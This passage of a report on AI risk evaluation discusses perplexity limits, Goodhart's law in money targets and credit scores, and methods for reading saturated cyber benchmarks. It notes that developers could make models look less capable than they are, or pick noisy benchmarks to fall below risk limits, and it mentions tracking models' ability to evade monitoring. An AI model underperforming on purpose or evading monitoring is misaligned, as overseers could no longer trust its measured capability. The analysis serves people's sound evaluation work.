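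Records of real incidents would remove that guess too, but they help little with rare disasters. If a table lists the yearly probability of an outbreak as 1% when it is really 0.1%, ten years without an outbreak are likely either way. Incidents are more informative about common crimes, where analysts have enough cases to notice a change.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Because a benchmark score can stop tracking capability for many reasons, some researchers would rather measure something more basic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.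 A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor AI. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

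Perplexity has no known perfect score. It must have a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) says that perplexity has tracked progress well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these examples, with capability measured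 on an index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A harm table based on loss would put GPT-4o and o3 in almost the same row and list GPT-4.5 as the most dangerous of the four. This is the reverse error again, since o3's extra capability barely lowers its loss.

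Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to game, because a developer can change it by choosing different training methods or test formats. A limit on perplexity would reward developers for making a model look less capable than it is, whereas the usual worry with harm benchmarks is that they will make it look more capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that treats the letter Z as impossible, so that ordinary text containing a Z would give it infinite perplexity. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

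Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In Ivanov's data on the 19 open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 index points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If the same holds for leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once a limit gives developers a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

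According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposed using other measurements alongside it. The two scientists therefore disagree mainly about how much a limit should depend on perplexity.

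## What happened to economic indicators once they were targeted?

In the 1970s, central banks had to decide how much policy should depend on a single measure, as Pachocki and Kaplan are now debating for perplexity. The banks chose the money supply, whose growth had tracked spending and inflation for years, but the relationship broke down. Three decades later, American mortgage lenders and investors had similar trouble with credit scores. Economists can work out much of what went wrong because they have records of the inflation and defaults that followed.

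### Goodhart's law and the missing money

The money supply is the cash and bank deposits that people and firms hold. A narrow measure, M1, counts cash and deposits that people can spend at once, while broader measures such as M2 and M3 add savings deposits. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for money growth to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with national income had been steadiest.

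By 1975 many of these relationships had failed. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the worst failures were in the measures that countries had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described the line as a humorous aside based on limited observation. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, his paper from the conference, reprinted in 1984, he called Britain's attempt to run its new monetary system troublesome and at times unhappy.

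American data show the size of the failure most clearly. *The Case of the Missing Money* (Goldfeld, 1976) used an equation that predicted Americans' money holdings from national output, interest rates and their holdings in the previous quarter. Goldfeld fitted it to data from 1952 to 1973, then used it to predict the next ten quarters, feeding each prediction into the next. By mid-1976 the equation predicted holdings of $250 billion in 1972 prices, but people held only $228 billion. The error was 9.8%, compared with 2.6% when he tested the same kind of equation over ten earlier quarters.

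New financial products explain some of the gap. Businesses and state governments had started to keep spare cash in savings accounts, and some households had interest-paying accounts on which they could write cheques. Business loans, which often required borrowers to keep some money on deposit, had also fallen. Goldfeld estimated that these changes accounted for about 20% of the error. He could not measure other changes, such as overdrafts and transfers by telephone. The period also included the worst recession since the war and the highest interest rates in many years, so conditions were unlike those in the equation's data.

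Targeting is a less convincing explanation. The United States began to publish money targets in 1975, when the equation's prediction was already $9.5 billion too high, over 40% of its eventual error. Goldfeld's more detailed equations for separate sectors date the start of the errors to early 1975, so the timing is inconclusive. But the new savings accounts gave ordinary firms an obvious reason to keep less in their current accounts, and published targets did not.

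### Britain's sterling M3 targets

Until 1971 the Bank of England capped bank lending, and the main banks agreed among themselves what interest to pay on deposits. Reforms that year ended both arrangements. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls that he and two colleagues wrote papers in 1969 on how to replace the caps, all arguing that the Bank would still need some power to stop banks from bidding against one another for deposits. After the reforms, broad money grew extremely fast relative to incomes. Fforde (1982), an adviser to the Bank's governor, reports in his history *Setting monetary objectives* that equations based on 1960s data "proved useless" after the changes. Because the reforms were such an obvious cause of the breakdown, many economists expected the old relationship between money and incomes to return.

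The British government published its first target for M3 in 1976. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government based a four-year plan to reduce inflation on sterling M3, which leaves out foreign-currency deposits. The plan was to bring growth in sterling M3 down to about 6% a year by 1983–84.

| Financial year | Target for sterling M3 growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 17.9% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 14.7% |
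| 1982–83 | 8–12% | 11.8% |

The targets come from Budget speeches in Hansard (1980, 1981, 1982), the official record of Parliament, and the outcomes come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1991). The target periods don't match the financial years exactly, but the overshoots in the first two years are far too large to be explained by this mismatch. Growth was within the target range in the third year, after the government had raised the range. By 1986–87 growth was back up to 18.8%.

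Sterling M3 missed its target and also stopped predicting inflation. In December 1980 the Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that its underlying growth was about 20% a year. According to Hansard, an MP asked whether he expected similar inflation 18 to 30 months later and suggested that, if not, the theory behind the targets was in doubt. Inflation was about 9% in mid-1982 and below 4% in mid-1983. The government had by then stopped following the measure closely. It cut interest rates from 17% to 12% between July 1980 and March 1981, even though money growth was above target, because a deep recession and a strong pound suggested that policy was already tight.

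### Targeting, deregulation or new products?

In Britain, the relationship between broad money and national income broke down after the 1971 banking deregulation, five years before the first published money target, so published targets can't have caused the initial breakdown. Deregulation is a better explanation, because it let banks compete for deposits and attract money that people would otherwise have kept elsewhere.

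*The 1981 Budget*, a history of that year's policy, says that M1's relationship with national income had survived the 1970s, while the relationship between sterling M3 and inflation had not. This contrast fits Goodhart's argument, since Britain was targeting only sterling M3, but deregulation would also have produced it, because M1 left out many of the deposits that banks had begun to compete for. Fforde disputed M1's advantage, writing that it had not recently tracked income better than M3 and that colleagues who converted to M1 soon lost faith in it.

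The pressure to control money distorted the figures in one clear case. From the end of 1973, the Bank of England at times restricted the growth of banks' deposits, a measure known as the "corset". Banks and their customers got round it by arranging credit that did not appear on banks' balance sheets. This reduced the recorded money supply by more than it reduced the credit available. The government abolished the corset in June 1980, and some of this credit returned to the balance sheets. Annual growth in M3 jumped from 12.5% in June to 17.1% in July, according to monthly figures in Hansard. M1 grew by only 5.5% in the year to July.

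The American money-supply measures failed one after another. The Federal Reserve played down M1 in 1987 in favour of M2, then dropped M2 as a formal indicator in 1993, according to remarks by Thomas Hoenig, a Federal Reserve official, quoted by the market-commentary site Wrightson. Greenspan (1993), then the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that if the old relationship had held, M2's slow growth would have pointed to a severe contraction, but the economy was growing. He attributed the gap largely to savings banks shrinking after heavy losses and savers moving their deposits into bond and stock funds. Neither had much to do with M2 being used to guide policy, and Greenspan said that the Federal Reserve had never followed it single-mindedly.

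Greenspan thought M2 might become reliable again once these changes were complete. After 2020, some economists argued that money growth had regained some value as a signal. American M2 grew by about a quarter in the year to February 2021, and by June 2022 consumer prices were 9% higher than a year before. Most forecasters had long ignored money growth and had expected much less inflation. But one episode is weak evidence, and the pandemic also disrupted supplies of goods and led governments to spend heavily. M2 then shrank in 2023 without a recession. Very fast money growth may be a useful warning even if moderate changes have little predictive value.

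### The Lucas critique

Goodhart's line is a popular summary of a general argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. A relationship fitted to past data depends on how people behaved under past policy. If a new policy gives them reason to behave differently, the relationship may no longer hold, even if the statistics were sound. A central bank therefore can't assume that an equation estimated before it adopted a target will stay accurate afterwards.

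According to the Lucas critique, a relationship may change, but it doesn't have to. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, published by Australia's central bank, notes that people face adjustment costs, so small policy changes may barely change their behaviour. It is also hard to confirm that a particular breakdown happened for Lucas's reason. In the 1980s, American spending grew more slowly relative to the money supply than forecasters expected. This could have been because lower inflation made people more willing to hold money, or because deregulation changed the accounts on offer. Gavin and Dewald noted in *The Effect of Disinflationary Policies on Monetary Velocity* that earlier studies, mostly of American data, had found little effect from policies to reduce inflation.

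### Mortgages on either side of 620

Credit scores show changing behaviour in more detail, because researchers can compare individual loans. FICO, the usual American score, runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores for borrowers who are more likely to repay. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* explains that in the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large companies that buy mortgages from lenders, published research linking about half of defaults to borrowers with scores below 620. The 620 threshold became a rule of thumb in the industry.

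By the 2000s, lenders were selling many of their riskier mortgages to be pooled into securities for investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value, but not everything a loan officer might learn by asking questions, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Lenders therefore had less reason to ask those questions when they planned to sell the loan.

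In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) looked for this effect on either side of a credit score of 620. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but loans to those at 621 were easier to sell. The researchers concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers supplied little proof of income, because a lender's own checks matter most there. About twice as many of these securitised loans lay just above 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, although the borrowers' higher scores implied slightly fewer defaults. Keys and colleagues concluded that easier resale had made lenders less careful.

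Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, offered another explanation for the jump in defaults at a credit score of 620. Careful checks cost about the same for every applicant but prevent more losses among riskier ones, so lenders profit from checking thoroughly only below some score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had recommended such cutoffs to lenders. Lenders who used 620 as the cutoff would check less carefully above it, so defaults would jump there even if lenders sold no larger share of those loans. In a large sample of mortgages that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in the number of loans and in defaults at 620, but no jump in the share of loans sold.

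Keys and colleagues replied that this evidence mixed loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans bought by private investors, and that the resale rule applied to low-documentation loans in the private market. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) later compared prime and subprime mortgages in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*. They again found the effect in low-documentation subprime loans, where it worked through borrower traits that lenders did not report. Bubb and Kaufman's results are good evidence that a jump in defaults at a cutoff does not by itself show that securitisation caused it. But under both explanations, lenders checked less carefully above 620, and this changed what a score meant.

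### A default model fitted in calmer years

In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied how such changes affected the statistical models that predicted defaults, using securitised subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. Over those years, interest rates on new loans depended increasingly on the facts lenders reported to investors. Lenders put less weight on everything else they could learn about borrowers, so among borrowers who looked the same on paper, those who got loans became riskier.

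The researchers fitted a default model to loans from the early years, when securitisation was less common, and applied it to later ones. The model predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers with low scores or little documentation, for whom the unreported facts mattered most. Falling house prices probably added to defaults on the latest loans in the data, and would have hurt weak borrowers most. But falling prices can't easily explain why interest rates had come to reflect less of what lenders could find out about borrowers.

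The mechanism is easiest to see by writing *q* for the unreported quality of a borrower. The default rate at a given score is an average over the different kinds of borrower with that score:

P(default | score) = Σ P(default | score, *q*) × P(*q* | score)

In a hypothetical group of borrowers with a credit score of 640, sound borrowers default 5% of the time and shaky ones 25%. If three-quarters of the borrowers are sound, the default rate is 10%. If lenders stop checking borrowers and only 35% are sound, it rises to 18%. The rate rises because the mix of borrowers has changed, even though neither kind has become riskier and the scoring formula is the same. The Lucas critique warns about this kind of change.

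### Ranking borrowers and predicting defaults

A score can do two jobs, and a change like this damages them to different degrees. Discrimination means ranking cases correctly, so that riskier borrowers get worse scores. Calibration means attaching the right probability to each score. Suppose the odds of default double at every score:

| Credit score | Default rate before | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|
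| 580 | 20% | 33% |
| 640 | 10% | 18% |
| 700 | 5% | 10% |

The score still ranks borrowers in the right order, but a lender using the old probabilities would expect barely half the defaults it gets at 640. The remedy is simple if the lender has recent data. Lenders commonly use a formula such as

log odds of default = *a* − *b* × score

and they can estimate *a* again from recent loans. Raising *a* increases the default rate at every score without changing the order. A lender willing to accept a 10% default rate would then move its cutoff from 640 to about 700. If *b* has fallen towards zero, however, the score no longer separates good borrowers from bad ones, and adjusting the probabilities can't restore the lost information.

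In the mortgage data, the model of Rajan and colleagues was most wrong for particular kinds of borrower, so applying one correction to everyone would have left it too optimistic about some and too pessimistic about others. In the loans that Keys and colleagues studied, scores around 620 even ranked borrowers in the wrong order. Scores were still useful across the wider range, where a borrower at 750 remained a much better risk than one at 580.

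### Four variants of Goodhart's law

People now apply Goodhart's law to several different problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, all of which begin with someone using a measure as a stand-in for a goal.

Regressional Goodhart arises because any imperfect measure contains noise, so picking the highest values also picks cases where the noise happened to raise the score. If noise makes up half of the variation in a measure, a case that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes this variant as the easiest to correct, because the amount of noise determines how much to discount a high score. Central banks that picked the money measure with the steadiest record probably picked one that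 had been lucky. Luck would explain some decline, but not why the chosen measures did worse than the rejected ones.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held in ordinary conditions fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Goldfeld's equation may have failed partly for this reason, since recession and inflation had taken the economy outside the range of his earlier data.

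Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's action changes the connection between measure and goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without improving anyone's learning. Britain's government did something similar through "overfunding", which meant borrowing more from the public than it needed and using the extra money, in effect, to finance banks' lending to companies. This restrained M3 while companies still got credit. The 1971 reforms also fit this variant, because the authorities changed the banking system whose past behaviour they were using to predict money growth.

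Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, and the mortgage lenders are the clearest example. Investors paid for loans that looked good on the reported facts, and lenders supplied such loans with less regard for everything else. The banks that got round the corset are another example. The spread of bond and stock funds that undermined M2 fits none of the four variants, because Manheim and Garrabrant require the breakdown to be caused by trying to optimise a measure.

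The damage done by optimising a measure depends on how large the gap between the measure and the goal can become. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap's distribution. The strong form is more likely when very large gaps are less rare, because the cases with the highest measured values are then mostly those with the largest gaps.

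### How far benchmarks resemble these cases

A harm probability tied to a benchmark score also assumes that models earn that score in a certain mix of ways. Developers change that mix when they train models on benchmark-like tasks, as lenders changed the mix of borrowers with credit scores of 640. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, even if developers don't intend to mislead anyone. The extremal variant could affect the estimates for models stronger than any that existed when the experts answered, because the experts had to extrapolate beyond the models they had seen.

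The comparison is weaker in other ways. Central banks and lenders started with relationships that had held in real data for years. A score-to-harm table starts with experts' judgments, so it can be wrong from the start, even if no one has targeted the score. Mortgage lenders also always preferred loans that looked better, whereas a developer may want a low score if the table decides which safeguards it must pay for, much as Kaplan feared with a perplexity limit. However, researchers can check a suspicious score with new tasks, while no central bank could rerun an economy to check its money equation.

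The greatest difference between credit scores and AI benchmarks is how often anyone observes the outcome. Suppose a lender's table gives a default rate of 10% and the true rate has risen to 18%. A little over 100 loans would give the lender an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If a harm table gives a catastrophe a 1% chance per year and the true figure is 2%, the same test would need more than 800 years of data. Credit scores still ranked most borrowers correctly after the default rates tied to them had changed, and a benchmark may likewise keep ranking models correctly by danger after its probabilities become inaccurate. But analysts would have to recalibrate the probability of a rare disaster from laboratory trials, near misses or new expert judgments, because there would be too few disasters to count.

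Common crimes such as ransomware are more like mortgages in that they produce plenty of data, but even plentiful data can arrive too late. Many borrowers who took out mortgages in 2006 defaulted in 2007 and 2008, after investors had bought the loans at prices based on earlier default rates.

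## What can a benchmark that every strong model passes still show?

Records of actual harm may arrive too late to correct a harm table, but every benchmark run produces evidence immediately. Recording only a pass or fail discards most of that evidence. Each run also leaves a full transcript of what the model wrote, which commands it ran and what those commands returned. Two models that solve the same task may differ in how many failed approaches they try, how much computing they use, and whether they would succeed again.

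Even one extra grade in the scoring helps distinguish strong models. In the Firefox 147 test, Anthropic gives half a point for partial control of the program and a full point for a working attack. Claude Opus 5 earned at least half a point in 87% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90%, so a pass mark of half a point would make them look nearly equal. But Opus 5 produced a working attack in only 52% of attempts, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Extra grades stop helping once models earn full marks almost every time, as Mythos 5.1 did on this test, and the remaining evidence is in how the models reached those scores.

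### Simulating saturation with older models

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether transcripts of correct answers can show how capable a model is. They could not have checked their predictions on a benchmark that every model has fully solved, so they used older models and benchmarks and hid the tasks that some of the best models had failed.

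The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release, with up to eight in each group, and used each group as references for predicting the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it on their first attempt. They estimated each model's true capability from its results on the remaining, harder tasks, using an item response model, which allows for differences in difficulty between tasks. The study covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Its cyber tasks were 39 from Cybench and 78 from InterCode-CTF, another set of hacking puzzles.

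The researchers then tried to predict true capability from correct transcripts on up to 100 saturated tasks. They compared four methods:

- **Pairwise judging:** a language model reads two correct transcripts of the same task and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders.
- **Absolute scoring:** a language model reads one transcript at a time and rates the model's capability from 1 to 10.
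- **Text features:** a formula uses simple counts, such as the length of the transcript, the number of tool calls and the frequency of hedging words.
- **Embeddings:** software turns each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a formula predicts capability from those numbers.

The baseline used only scores. Every answer in the sample was correct, so the scores could not distinguish between the new models, and the baseline assigned each one the average capability of the reference models.

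Pairwise judging needs a way to turn verdicts into a capability estimate. The researchers first had the judge compare reference models, whose capabilities they knew. If one model wins *w* of *n* comparisons against another, they assume that

log[(*w* + 1) / (*n* − *w* + 1)] ≈ *k* × (difference in capability)

and estimate *k*, the judge's sensitivity to capability. Suppose *k* is 1 and a new model wins 15 of 20 comparisons with a reference model whose capability is 1.0. The left side is log(16/6), or about 1, so the new model's capability is about 2.0. The final estimate combines many such comparisons.

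The table shows the average squared error for 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026.

| Method | All four areas | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Text features | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 | 1.48 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the error by a factor of 5.3. Across the four areas, none of the other methods significantly beat the baseline on the researchers' main measure, which penalises confident mistakes, though embeddings and absolute scoring reduced the squared error somewhat.

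In cybersecurity, an average squared error of 0.26 means a typical error of about 0.5 units. The average cyber capability of the models in the study rose by about 0.9 units between late 2025 and early 2026, so a typical error equals three or four months of progress. Estimates this accurate can distinguish one generation of models from the next, but can't reliably rank models of similar capability. Judging all the pairs cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models. Using only a tenth of the tasks cost about $6 and still beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

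### What the judge responded to

Most of the useful information was in the models' reasoning and tool calls, and in cyber tasks it was concentrated near the end of the transcript. A judge that read only the final third of each transcript still beat the baseline, while one that read only the first or middle third did not. Perhaps most models explore a target in similar ways and differ more in how they turn a discovery into a working attack.

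Outsiders usually can't see the reasoning of the leading companies' models. Hamada and colleagues tested six such models on coding tasks without seeing their reasoning, and pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six. They did not repeat this check on cyber tasks.

The judge can also pick the stronger model for a poor reason. In a physics example, it preferred the stronger model's answer because that model proved a step the weaker one had only stated. The judge missed a false statement in the proof. If judges reward the appearance of careful work, a developer could change the estimate by training a model to write differently, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

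The main tests were also easier than full saturation, because weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" tasks. When Hamada and colleagues kept only tasks that every model in the period had solved, the error of pairwise judging in cybersecurity rose from 19% to 40% of the baseline's error. In science it rose to 118%, so the method no longer helped. The method probably holds up better in cybersecurity because transcripts of hacking tasks are long and leave room for models to differ even when all of them succeed.

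### The failure on the first reasoning models

Pairwise judging failed badly in mathematics for models released in early 2025. Five of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and none of the reference models did this. Pairwise judging underestimated the true capability of these five by 2.1 to 3.0 units, a large error given that the average model in the study had gained only about 0.4 units in mathematics over the previous half-year. The average squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for the other three. Over all eight, pairwise judging did slightly worse than the baseline. Text features did far worse, with an error of 578, probably because the formula was not fitted to transcripts like these.

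The extra text was only part of the problem. Hiding the reasoning from the judge cut the error to 3.37, and even that reduction could have been due to chance.

A risk assessor most needs a good estimate when a new kind of model appears, because it can break the recent trend. For an ordinary successor to a known model, that trend already gives a reasonable guess. Here the method made the models look safer than they were, and its error bars would not have revealed this error. Hamada and colleagues set the width of the bars by predicting each reference model from the others, so the bars reflect only how well the method works on older models. The study's cyber predictions start with models from late 2025, after this change, so they can't show whether hacking transcripts would have misled the judge too.

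Greater capability alone did not cause the failure. In the late-2025 and early-2026 results, the error of pairwise judging did not grow as new models surpassed the best reference model by more. An assessor could therefore trust the method more for a stronger model of a familiar kind, and stop using it when a developer changes how its models work.

The reference models also need regular replacement. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023. To measure the capability of new references, analysts need tasks that some of them still fail. Cybench no longer has such tasks for the strongest models, so transcripts can keep an old benchmark useful only if analysts also have a harder one.

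### Stricter definitions of success

Evaluators can also use simpler remedies that need no judge, such as counting only first attempts instead of the best of many. This makes sense when a failed attack would alert the victim. Claude Opus 4.6 scored seven points below the maximum on Cybench by this measure in February 2026, but reached the maximum after Anthropic corrected the grading.

Evaluators can also count only the tasks that a model solves on every run, which *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes from average success. A model that averages 93% might solve the same 93% of tasks on every run and always fail the rest, or it might have a 93% chance of solving each task on any given run. Over ten runs, it would solve 93% of the tasks every time in the first case, but only about 48% in the second.

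Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task in all ten runs, so this measure is saturated too. More runs could still reveal weaknesses, because a model with a 74% chance of solving a particular task has about a 5% chance of solving it ten times in a row. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures how similar a model's steps and resource use are from run to run, and both can vary even when the model always succeeds.

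Removing hints is another option. Cybench comes with subtasks that break each problem into intermediate steps, and its leaderboard lists scores with and without them. Anthropic doesn't mention using subtasks in its own runs, so it probably had no such hints to remove. CyberGym does give models a hint, a description of the flaw, and Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by only about six points there. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, which gives no clues about the flaw, Mythos 5 led by more than 40 points. Opus 4.8 found a crash in only 38.5% of targets. The two tests use different targets, so the missing hints may not fully explain the larger lead.

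### Effort and cost on Cybench

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran 39 Cybench tasks three times per model and stopped any run that cost more than $2.10. The middle column below shows the share of runs each model solved, excluding those it refused.

| Model | Solved | Refused | Solved, leaving out refusals | Tool calls per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
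| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 6% | 100% | 21 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86% | 0% | 86% | 145 | $1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 4% | 79% | 24 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 66% | 33% | 99% | 16 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 91% | 100% | 1 | $0.42 |

The raw success rates are misleading because refusals count as failures. Sol looks almost incapable, but it solved all 11 runs it did not refuse. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs, so its score of zero doesn't measure its skill. A harm probability looked up from these scores would be far too low for criminals who can bypass the safeguards.

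The cost limit also makes the scores partly reflect price. Opus 4.8 solved 79% of the tasks it attempted, although the older Opus 4.6 solved everything in Anthropic's corrected results. Opus 4.8 cost nearly three times as much per solved task as GPT-5.5, so the limit probably cut some of its runs short. DeepSeek v4 Flash made seven times as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 but cost only 25% more per solved task. Price helps in estimating how many attacks a gang can afford, but the number of steps a model takes is closer to a measure of its skill.

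The number of steps a model takes is weak evidence of what it could do on harder tasks. Hamada and colleagues included the number of tool calls and the length of transcripts among their text features, and in cybersecurity the method using those features had a larger error than the baseline. Their judge probably did better because it could read the steps themselves.

Lower token budgets can also hide ability. The AI Security Institute found that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. An evaluator could therefore shrink the budget on a saturated benchmark until models begin to fail, and compare them there. But this favours models that are quick on easy problems, and a well-funded attacker would care more about success on tasks that need large budgets.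 For example, no model finished the simulated attack *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

### From a capability estimate to a harm probability

All these methods measure capability or effort, not harm. Pairwise judging is the most useful for a harm table because it gives a capability estimate, θ, with a range of uncertainty around it. That range can replace the assumed spread of capabilities above the ceiling in the calculation for a perfect score:

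P(harm | transcripts) = ∫ *h*(θ) *p*(θ | transcripts) dθ

Here *h*(θ) is the experts' harm curve, as before, and *p*(θ | transcripts) describes how probable each capability level is given the transcripts. Hamada and colleagues model the second term with a Student-*t* distribution, a bell curve with thick tails, because they have only seven or eight reference models to estimate the error from.

In the earlier worked example, an assumed average excess of three doublings of task length gave a harm probability of 0.69, but the middle 90% of models ranged from 0.51 to 1. Suppose we estimate from transcripts, using eight reference models, that a particular model is three doublings above the ceiling, with a typical error of one doubling. Its harm probability is about 0.71, close to the earlier average, but the 90% range is much narrower, from 0.58 to 0.84. If the model is of a new kind and the estimate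 is three doublings too low, the right figure is 0.92, well above that range.

An analyst would first have to convert the study's capability units into doublings of task length. This is possible because Cybench tasks have both a human solve time and an estimated difficulty, but the conversion would be an extrapolation above the hardest task.

Experts still have to supply the harm curve, and if the pilot's Group B is right, even a large correction to the capability estimate would barely change the harm probability.

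## Can a harder benchmark take over the old table?

An analyst could also use the harder benchmark that the transcript method needs more directly, by running a new model on it, converting the result into a Cybench score and looking up that score in the experts' table. Educational testers have had to make scores from different tests comparable since the First World War, when the US Army wrote several versions of an intelligence test to prevent cheating and had to check that they were about equally difficult.

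### Linking and equating

Linking is any method of relating scores on two tests. Equating is the strict case in which the scores become interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which test someone took. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a current standard text, describes ways to collect the data for linking, two of which are especially relevant to AI.

One uses common test-takers. The same people take both tests, and the analyst lines up the two sets of scores. In the simplest version,

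equivalent score on B = mean of B + (spread of B / spread of A) × (score on A − mean of A)

where the spread is the standard deviation. If test A has a mean of 60 and a spread of 10, and test B a mean of 40 and a spread of 20, then 70 on A corresponds to 60 on B. People may get tired during the second test or learn something from the first. AI models do neither if every run starts afresh, so this design suits them better than it suits students.

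The other design uses common items. Different groups take the two tests, but both also answer a shared set of questions, called an anchor. A group that does better on the anchor is more able, so the analyst can separate differences in ability from differences in difficulty between the tests. This does not work when the old benchmark is saturated. Strong models solve every Cybench task, so including some of those tasks in a new benchmark would not show how much the models differ.

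Scores are interchangeable only under strict conditions. Moses lists six, which *Linking and Equating* (Holland and Dorans, 2006) compiled from earlier work.

| Condition for equating | Cybench and its possible successors |
|---|---|
| Both tests measure the same skill | Cybench has contest puzzles, ExploitBench has flaws in a real browser engine |
| Test-takers work under the same conditions | Attempts, tools and token budgets differ |
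| Both tests are highly and equally reliable | Cybench has 40 tasks, CyberGym has 1,507 |
| No test-taker has a reason to prefer either test | Strong models reach the ceiling on one and not the other |
| The conversion is the same for every group | Developers' models have different strengths |
| Converting a score there and back returns the same score | Depends on the statistical method |

Moses treats these as goals that even school exams don't meet perfectly, but AI benchmarks miss most of them by a wide margin. Test conditions are one example. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined 923,158 results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents and found that scores can depend heavily on how a benchmark combines its separate checks. One benchmark of legal work has about 60 checks per task and counts a task as solved only if the model passes all of them. A model with an independent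 95% chance of passing each check would solve fewer than 5% of the tasks.

The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) repeats old testing lore that people who expect to do badly should pick the less reliable test, because luck is more likely to help them. A developer whose model is slightly above a risk limit has the same reason to prefer a 40-task benchmark, where chance is more likely to put the score below the limit.

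A conversion can also depend on who took the tests. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced measures of how much a conversion varies between groups. The National Research Council reports that when researchers linked North Carolina's mathematics test to a national one, they had to adjust the link by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. With AI models, the groups most likely to matter are different developers' model families.

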